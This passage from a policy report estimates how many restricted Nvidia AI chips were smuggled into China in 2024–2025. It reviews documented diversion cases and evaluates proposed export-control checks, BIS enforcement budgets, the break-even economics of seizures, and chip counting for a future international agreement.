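The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Grunewald and Fist took the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 distributors and assumed the true number could be half or double that. For 2024, they use a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month (204 to 12,000 a year). Epoch AI uses the same figures for 2024.

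For ranges this wide, a reasonable middle value is the square root of the product of the low and high ends. That gives about 75 vendors selling 1,565 chips each, or roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, while the rest go to users who arrange their own imports. Dividing by 0.82 to include the rest gives about 144,000 chips for 2024.

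The number of chips per vendor is the weakest input. Grunewald and Fist calculate from news reports that the average vendor sold only about 200 chips a year, which they use as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips a year. They assume higher sales because reporters also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. They acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, but think some large smugglers may have escaped attention.

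They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. If every listing had the average stock, that would be:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

Only some sellers on one of the sites gave this information, and some listings were probably fake. Grunewald and Fist therefore treat the result mainly as evidence that a market exists. Duplicate offers from brokers would also inflate the counts of stock and vendors.

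For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to 20 to 200 vendors because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also allows for much larger sales per vendor during the H20 ban, to account for resellers as large as Gate of the Era. The resale route gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents over both years, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two routes

In each run of the simulation, Epoch AI draws one total from each route and averages them, giving more weight to diversion because indictments give specific quantities for some of those cases. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure of 700,000 than to the diversion figure of 530,000, even though diversion gets more weight.

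The median of the averages is higher than the weighted average of the two medians because both routes allow for a small chance of a very large total. Very high draws raise the average by more than low ones can reduce it. For example, if one draw is 300,000 and the other is 1.5 million, their simple average is 900,000.

Averaging also narrows the range, because the two methods seldom produce extreme values in the same run. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the methods' errors are independent. Five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both methods rely on the same newspapers. If those newspapers exaggerate the trade, both estimates will be too high, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

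### Estimates that share inputs

Grunewald and Fist put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI converted the estimates into the same unit.

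| Median, in H100-equivalents | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | Uses Grunewald and Fist's figure | 159,000 |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | No estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range for both years | No estimate | 194,000–1.3 million | 294,000–1.6 million |

ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100, although Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third were weaker A100s. Counting them as the equivalent of 103,000 H100s instead would reduce ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. Epoch AI has a higher figure for 2025 mainly because it assumes that roughly half the chips smuggled that year were B200s or B300s.

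These estimates agree within their very wide ranges, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI took its range for vendors' sales from them. All three rely on the same newspaper investigations from 2024. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also use the Financial Times' report of $1 billion in sales and the Super Micro indictment. An error in any of these sources would affect more than one estimate.

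Other apparent confirmations come from the same reporting. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told a House committee in 2025 that eight smuggling networks had each completed transactions worth more than $100 million, but he was citing interviews by The Information, which Grunewald and Fist also used. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the group added its smuggling estimate to its database of chip owners on 30 April, so a figure for China taken from that database since then cannot be used to check the estimate.

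The estimates have also changed a lot as evidence arrived. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was 11 times as high. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents because of the Super Micro case alone.

Grunewald and Fist may still have underestimated smuggling by cloud companies that buy chips for their own data centres and secretly send some to China. They gave only a 20% chance that this happened on a large scale in 2024. US officials suspect that Megaspeed did this, though the company denies it.

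### New evidence since April 2026

Customs records are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $33,800 a chip, the average for Megaspeed's imports, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 95,000 chips. That is about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips, and it covers only one route.

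Smugglers could cause this kind of mismatch by concealing the destination when goods leave Malaysia but declaring the goods when they enter China, where receiving the chips is legal. But two countries' records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country on the way.

The evidence on Megaspeed has become more contradictory. Nvidia at first found about 86,000 of the company's 136,000 chips, but said after visiting more warehouses that it had identified "substantially" all of them, according to Grunewald. It did not say how many chips it found in those warehouses. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, the total in Epoch AI's case list falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

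A newer allegation would raise the total. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* reported in November that Alice Huang had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Two people who know her said about 240,000 restricted chips entered China this way. That is more than all 12 cases on Epoch AI's list combined, though some may be the same chips that Megaspeed bought. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) notes that the network supplied remote access as well as hardware, and that the broadcast it summarises did not establish how much hardware physically reached China.

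Reporters have traced far fewer than the alleged 240,000 chips. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, traced nearly 400 servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. At eight chips each, those servers would hold about 3,200 chips, just over 1% of the alleged total.

None of the three estimates covers 2026, and the 2025 figures are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI thinks the exposure of several large schemes may have reduced smuggling. The steep rise in Chinese B300 prices fits this view, although strong demand could also explain it. Legal sales have done little to replace smuggled chips. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States decided in December 2025 to allow them.

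### Legal purchases and rented chips

Smuggled chips account for about a sixth of the computing power available to Chinese companies, which ChinaTalk's estimates put at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total. The rest includes about 460,000 from foreign chips bought legally, 904,000 from chips designed by Chinese companies, and roughly 1,026,000 that Chinese companies can rent in other countries.

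ChinaTalk separately estimated the total from how much computing Chinese companies need for their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement between the two totals is only weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled, because even if ChinaTalk had counted twice as many smuggled chips as there are, correcting the error would reduce its total by only 8%.

The rental figure is even less certain than the smuggling estimate, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the communication delay between China and the data centres. This objection is weak, because the chips need fast links to each other but not to the engineers in China.

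China may soon get far more computing power by renting chips remotely than by smuggling them. The South China Morning Post, as cited by the Russian trade site ServerNews, forecast in October 2026 that China's remote access would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents that year to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came before BIS restricted such rentals in November, so it is probably too high.

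### Time needed for a large training run

What China can do with smuggled chips depends on how many of them one developer can use together. Consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 2,000 H100s would perform:

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,000 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

The run would take about 126 million seconds, or four years. With 100,000 H100s, it would take about a month.

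| H100-equivalents in one cluster | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 years |
| 6,300 | 15 months |
| 20,000 | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

The cluster in the second row is roughly the size of the Guizhou data centre that 财经杂志 described, if each machine there holds eight chips and a B300 counts as a B200. The calculation assumes that large clusters are as efficient as small ones, but in practice large clusters lose more time to faulty chips and communication. Clusters of smuggled chips may do worse still because Nvidia does not service them.

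The risk posed by Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents therefore depends on how the chips are distributed. If 330 owners had 2,000 each, none of them could complete this run in less than four years, but a single developer with 100,000 could finish it in a month. A much smaller total could also pose a greater risk if most of the chips were in one place.

The available evidence suggests that smuggled chips are spread across many modest holdings. Vendors described orders of a few hundred or a few thousand chips, and the servers that the New York Times traced average only about 1,100 chips for each of the three companies. But small orders are also the easiest for reporters to find. The alleged Super Micro shipments were large enough to fill a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the number of buyers who shared them has not come out in the case.

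Scattered servers can separately answer users' questions, run small experiments and generate training data, so having the chips in one place matters less for these tasks. The total number of smuggled chips is then a better guide to their value.

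## What the cases have in common and what monitoring could achieve

Almost every documented scheme left a record that contradicted the buyer's story, but the company making the sale seldom had that record. The delays in the table run from the first known purchase or plan to the first known official action or, if there was none, to the first news report.

| Case and status | Size | Channel | Who held the decisive record | Check that failed | How it came to light | Delay |
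|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (one guilty plea, otherwise alleged) | $510 million to $2.5 billion of servers | Pass-through company | Freight firm that repacked the servers | Stock count and audit | Not public, though the seller's compliance team had doubts | 2 years 2 months |
| Keelung (alleged) | 74 servers exported, 56 stopped | False buyer helped by insiders | Data centre without enough space or power | Site visit | Irregular customs papers | About 10 months |
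| Hao Global (guilty plea) | Over 7,000 chips, exported or attempted | Domestic purchase, then smuggling | Bank that received money from China | Seller's customer check | Wrong shipping details, then a tip | 4 months |
| Janford (alleged) | 400 A100s exported, two shipments stopped | Front company | Bank that received money from China | Supplier's customer check | Not public | Up to 2 years 2 months |
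| Earthmade (alleged) | Over $300 million of servers | Dealer naming false users | Bank that saw shipping firms paying for servers | Users' declarations | Shipping and payment records | About 3 years |
| Megaspeed (disputed) | 136,000 chips imported, missing number unknown | Cloud company | Server makers and data-centre landlords, each in part | Ownership check and Nvidia's visits | Commerce Department monitoring | 10 to 21 months |
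| INF Tech (lawful when reported) | 2,304 chips | Rental | Indonesian operator | None applied | Reporters | No offence |
| Shanghai data centre (news report) | At least one 72-chip rack and one server | Unknown | Lenders | Unknown | Loan filings | About a year after the first loan |

The Shanghai hardware came to light because its owners borrowed against it. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes two companies with Blackwell equipment in a data centre linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 rack for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and a serial number in the loan documents identified the model. Shanghai Kezhan described a GB200 server when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency. Smugglers in New York allegedly paid men to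 cover up Nvidia's product codes, but the Shanghai borrowers had to tell their lenders what the machines were.

Sellers mostly judged buyers on evidence supplied by the buyer or by a colleague working with the buyer. Company-1's leases, Flying Tiger's data centre and Hao Global's user in Thailand all looked acceptable on paper. Banks, landlords and freight firms had information that did not fit this evidence, but none of them saw the whole transaction. BIS usually had no licence application to review.

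The cases differ most in how many chips a single buyer or broker handled. Company-1 in the Super Micro case and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. If those allegations are right, closer checks on a few large buyers would cover most of the known diversion. A seller can put pressure on a large buyer, which has premises and electricity bills and wants the next shipment, whereas a small broker can disappear after one sale. Smugglers would need 200 brokers, each handling as many chips as Janford, to move the 80,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to the Super Micro case, and investigators would need a separate case to stop each broker.

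Prosecutors and reporters have the most reason to pursue large buyers, so small lots may make up a larger share of the actual trade than of the known cases. Stricter checks on large orders would also encourage smugglers to split them.

### Checks that could start within a year

Avellar and Grunewald propose ten checks that they think BIS, exporters or private auditors could introduce within about a year. They judged the checks' cost and effectiveness qualitatively and did not test them. One of the checks is delay-based location verification, which the section "Tracking where chips are after sale" explains. The last column of the table below applies the other main checks to the known cases.

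| Check | Who would do it | Main cost | Their rating | Case it might have exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Staff time, much of which software could save | Low | Earthmade, if the auditor had contacted the named users |
| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | Travel and skilled inspectors | High | Super Micro, if inspectors had switched the machines on |
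| Fixed cameras | BIS or auditor | Secure cameras at each site | Medium | Super Micro, when the servers left |
| Video walkthrough | BIS or auditor, with the buyer's staff | A few hours of staff time | Medium | Keelung, if the auditor had asked to see the rented space |
| Random return request | BIS or auditor | Storage and trained staff at embassies | High | Super Micro, and possibly Megaspeed |
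| Enhanced ownership check | Exporter or auditor | Databases and analysts | Medium | Megaspeed and Janford |
| Audit of capacity sold | Cloud provider, then auditor or BIS | Access to billing and usage records | Medium | INF Tech, under the rules since November 2026 |

Document tracing follows the paperwork for a random sample of chips, much as certifiers of sustainable commodities already trace goods. As proposed, it would have missed Hao Global's first order, because it covers only exports and Lenovo's sale was domestic.

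On-site inspection gets the highest rating even though Company-1 allegedly staged two inspections in five months. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to get an inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the company's representatives before the visit. They would then check serial numbers on a random sample, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment works.

A list of names would not have exposed Sun, who allegedly posed as an assistant from a law firm, if Company-1 had put his false identity on it. Inspectors would have had to call the law firm to check. They do not always need a list of serial numbers, however. If a building is too small or has too little power for the number of chips the buyer bought, that alone is a reason to investigate.

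Fixed cameras cost less than repeated visits. Each camera would have a cryptographic certificate so auditors could tell which device the pictures came from. It would also be in view of another camera so nobody could cover it unseen. Nuclear inspectors use similar systems. The Super Micro case gives some support to the idea because surveillance cameras allegedly recorded the preparations for the December inspection. The cameras would have been more useful if an auditor had been watching the feed when the real servers left.

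At sites without fixed cameras, an auditor could direct an employee through the building by live video and ask to see particular racks. AI can now generate a convincing video of a data centre in real time, so the auditor might also need to ask the employee to hold up a code or open a server.

In a random return request, BIS would choose a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it by an established courier to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine the chip and send it back. BIS could lend the owner a replacement to limit the disruption. BIS would need a chip registry to choose from. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

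A small number of requests can reveal a large diversion. If a buyer has moved a share *f* of its chips, the probability that *n* random requests include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fifth of the chips were missing, roughly the share that prosecutors quantify in the Super Micro case, ten requests would include at least one missing chip 89% of the time. If only 1% were missing, ten requests would find one less than 10% of the time, and BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance of finding one. A request may fail for an innocent reason, such as a broken chip, so a failure would justify an inspection but not an immediate penalty.

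Enhanced ownership checks would have found several warning signs at Megaspeed. According to McGuire, who cites The New York Times, the company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its shares passed to a newly incorporated Singaporean company. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. An analyst could have advised against billions of dollars of sales without proving Chinese control. But these checks happen before a sale, so they cannot show what the buyer does with the chips.

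Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that auditors also review the exporters' checks. A BIS database would compare the exporters' reports with shipment records and flag any large customer without a report. It might also have helped after June 2025, when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres.

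Audits of capacity sold, discussed in the section "Identity checks for cloud customers and resellers", would have to change to fit the November 2026 rule. Avellar and Grunewald propose reports twice a year on the total number of operations each customer used. The rule instead limits the speed of the chips available to restricted customers, so an auditor would have to find the highest number of chips such customers had at any one time.

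### Private auditors and paid informants

Private auditors could do much of this work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS approve a list of firms that report in a standard format. Exporters or buyers would presumably pay for the audits. This would save BIS money but give auditors a reason to please their clients, as the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case allegedly did. BIS could reduce the risk by assigning auditors at random and withdrawing accreditation from any firm that missed an obvious fraud.

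People inside a scheme often know more than an auditor can find out. One of the men who relabelled boxes in New York, for example, was suspicious. Grunewald and Fist recommend paying informants a share of the resulting penalties, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Its programme pays 10% to 30% and has paid more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. Senators introduced a bill for a similar export-control programme in April 2025. Rewards would probably work better against firms with money than against brokers with few assets, such as Hao Global.

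### BIS's budget and staff

BIS has to police exports of far more than AI chips. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was $235 million, and it has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. The enforcement unit's budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million, its posts from 299 to 669, and its officials abroad from 25 to 65. Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that his agents had more cases and leads than they could handle.

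BIS would find it hard to hire that quickly. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS grew by 182 funded posts over 12 years and had no long-term workforce plan. The request would add 370 posts to the enforcement unit alone in one year. New agents would also need time to learn how the chip trade works.

The number of officials abroad has already risen. In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Kessler's figure of 25 a year later may include other officials, so the real increase could be smaller. Even 65 people could not regularly visit every data centre with controlled chips, because they would also have to check exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and other goods.

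Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that 290 agents and 23 support specialists would cost nearly $152 million. That is about $485,000 a post, somewhat less than the US price of one B300 server. BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, so Lutnick's claim is plausible for the agency as a whole. However, the recent settlements Kessler listed concerned chipmaking equipment, design software and car electronics, and came from large companies that, unlike most chip brokers, could pay.

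Enforcement budgets have also been small compared with the trade. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in three cases, more than twice what BIS spent on export enforcement in 2024. The requested $301 million would exceed both amounts, but Avellar and Grunewald think even the full $450 million would leave BIS short of resources, so they favour checks that private companies can carry out.

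### A licence for a company with an empty office

More money alone would not make official vetting reliable. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department approved New Matrix, a Chinese company, to assemble H200s into servers. When New York Times reporters visited its listed address in a Beijing industrial park, they found an empty space. The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it, according to *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026).

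New Matrix was 17 months old, and its owners had ties to a private equity fund that the United States had blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought it might be a front for companies associated with the fund. 彭 (2026) points out in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* that this is conjecture and that no government has confirmed it. The company could also have working premises somewhere else. But the reporters found that a second approved buyer also had an empty office, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

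Anyone who visited the address or read the company register could have seen these problems, even if BIS has little access inside China. Haste may be part of the explanation. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). A licence requirement lets officials examine a buyer, but they still need time and their superiors' support to refuse a licence.

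### When seizures wipe out the profit

Smuggling pays as long as the goods that get through earn more than all the goods cost. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for *c* each and sells them for *m* times as much, and officials seize a share *s* on the way. The smuggler earns (1 − s) × m × c for every server bought. This equals the cost when:

s = 1 − 1/m

| Example | Selling price ÷ cost | Share lost at which profit disappears |
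|---|---|---|
| B300 in China, late 2025 | 1.14 | 12% |
| 4,800 chips, bought for $180 million and sold for $230 million | 1.28 | 22% |
| 2,000 chips, bought for $50 million and sold for $103 million | 2.06 | 51% |
| B300 in China, October 2026 | 4.6 | 78% |

The B300 rows are less reliable than the two deals. They use the American price as the cost, but a smuggler may pay more than the usual price, and few buyers may have paid the October figure.

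The formula leaves out expenses and risks that would make smuggling not worthwhile at a lower loss rate. If freight, forged papers and brokers' fees add 10% to the purchase price, the break-even loss in the 4,800-chip deal falls from 22% to 14%. Delays tie up money while the chips lose value. The risk of prison also matters, especially to someone like a company manager, who could lose a salary and a career and may receive only a small part of the profit.

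Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Seizures make chips scarcer, which raises the price and lets smugglers lose a larger share of their shipments and still break even. If officials seized half of all shipments, smugglers could break even by selling the rest at twice their cost. Buyers in China have recently faced price increases much larger than that. The person who organises the shipment may also not bear the loss. Hao Global bought its chips with money from China, so its customers had the most to lose when agents seized the chips.

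Officials stopped a large part of the goods in the Gatekeeper and Keelung cases. In Keelung, they stopped 56 of 130 servers, or 43%. If Flying Tiger had paid about $500,000 for each of those 56 servers and not recovered them, it would have lost about $28 million, more than the $21.2 million that prosecutors say the completed sales earned. These cases are weak evidence about smuggling in general, because successful shipments rarely appear in court records.

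To take away the profit from a smuggled shipment, officials have to act before the chips arrive. The Super Micro servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 had been gone for about seven months when inspectors visited Company-1. By then the smugglers had presumably been paid and the buyers had their servers. Epoch AI's estimate that about a quarter of diverted computing power is discovered therefore does not mean that smugglers lose a quarter of their goods. Late discovery can still lead to prison sentences and warn sellers against the buyer's next order.

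### Stopping every leak

No combination of these checks could stop all diversion. Random requests would rarely reveal that a data centre had sold 1% of its chips, small domestic purchases need no licence, and American inspectors cannot follow chips into China.

Trying to stop the last few per cent would also be expensive for honest owners, since BIS would have to inspect even universities with a dozen chips. Avellar and Grunewald instead consider a check worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, and they expect the costs to add up when a smuggler has to defeat several checks at once.

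### Making large hidden clusters hard to assemble

A more realistic goal is to prevent any one unauthorised developer from collecting enough chips for the largest training runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 125 megawatts, not counting cooling. Outside China, a regulator can look for sites of that size and ask who uses them. Inside China, American officials might see the building but could not easily tell whose chips it held, so they would have to stop the chips before they arrived.

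A developer who bought 100,000 chips in lots of 400 would need 250 purchases. If each had a 5% chance of attracting an investigation, the developer could expect about 12 investigations. But the developer could use separate brokers, and an investigator who caught one might never identify the final buyer. Large orders are quicker and easier to combine, but inspections, return requests and ownership checks work best on them.

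Monitoring therefore has a reasonable chance of making such clusters slower and more expensive to build. It would do much less to limit work that scattered servers can handle.

### Whether the trade would simply move

Sceptics expect Chinese companies to replace smuggled chips with rented or domestic ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get about twice as much computing power from each of those sources as from smuggling, which supports part of this argument. Brookings' *Ball game's over* calls the effort to hold China back misguided. It points out that Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but that none had received a chip by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. Beijing evidently wants its companies to use Chinese chips even when good foreign ones are available, and stricter American controls help create a market for Chinese chips.

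Prices suggest that Chinese chips are not yet a full substitute for American ones. Buyers would have little reason to pay several times the American price for a B300, with no warranty and a risk of seizure, if a domestic chip did the same job. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable models trained entirely in China by early 2025 had used Chinese chips, though that evidence is nearly two years old. More recently, The Business Times reported that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

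Moonshot's estimate also shows why a move from smuggling to rental would help regulators: a provider can cut off access to a rented chip in Malaysia, but US officials can't disable a smuggled one in Shenzhen. The November rule requires a license for such rentals above a threshold, although customers can stay below it by splitting their demand among providers. A move to Chinese-made chips would be harder for regulators to address. Controls may delay Chinese developers for several years while giving Chinese chip makers customers they would not otherwise have had, and the monitoring described here would become less useful as those companies improved.

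### Counting chips for an international agreement

An international agreement to limit the training of advanced AI would need a better count of smuggled chips than anyone has now. Epoch AI's 90% range for chips smuggled by the end of 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The difference is enough for about 13 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, so an inspector could not use the estimate to rule out a hidden cluster.

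Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods that such an agreement could use later. The methods would work better if the governments involved cooperated. China could require its companies to declare their chips, and some of the information is already recorded there, such as the serial number in the Shanghai loan documents. Owners of smuggled chips would need some assurance that declaring them would not bring American sanctions. China would also have to open the production records of its own chip makers, and the United States would have to track domestic resales, which it does not do now.

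Even then, return requests and inspections could test only the chips on a declared list. The International Atomic Energy Agency met the same problem in Iraq, where it concentrated on inspecting individual facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to combine inspections with wider information about each country's nuclear capabilities. Chip inspectors could similarly compare declared stocks with factory output, electricity use, trade data and reports from insiders. New chips would be easiest to count, because few companies make them and inspectors could record each one as it left the factory. The millions of chips already in use would remain the main source of error until they wore out or their owners declared them.
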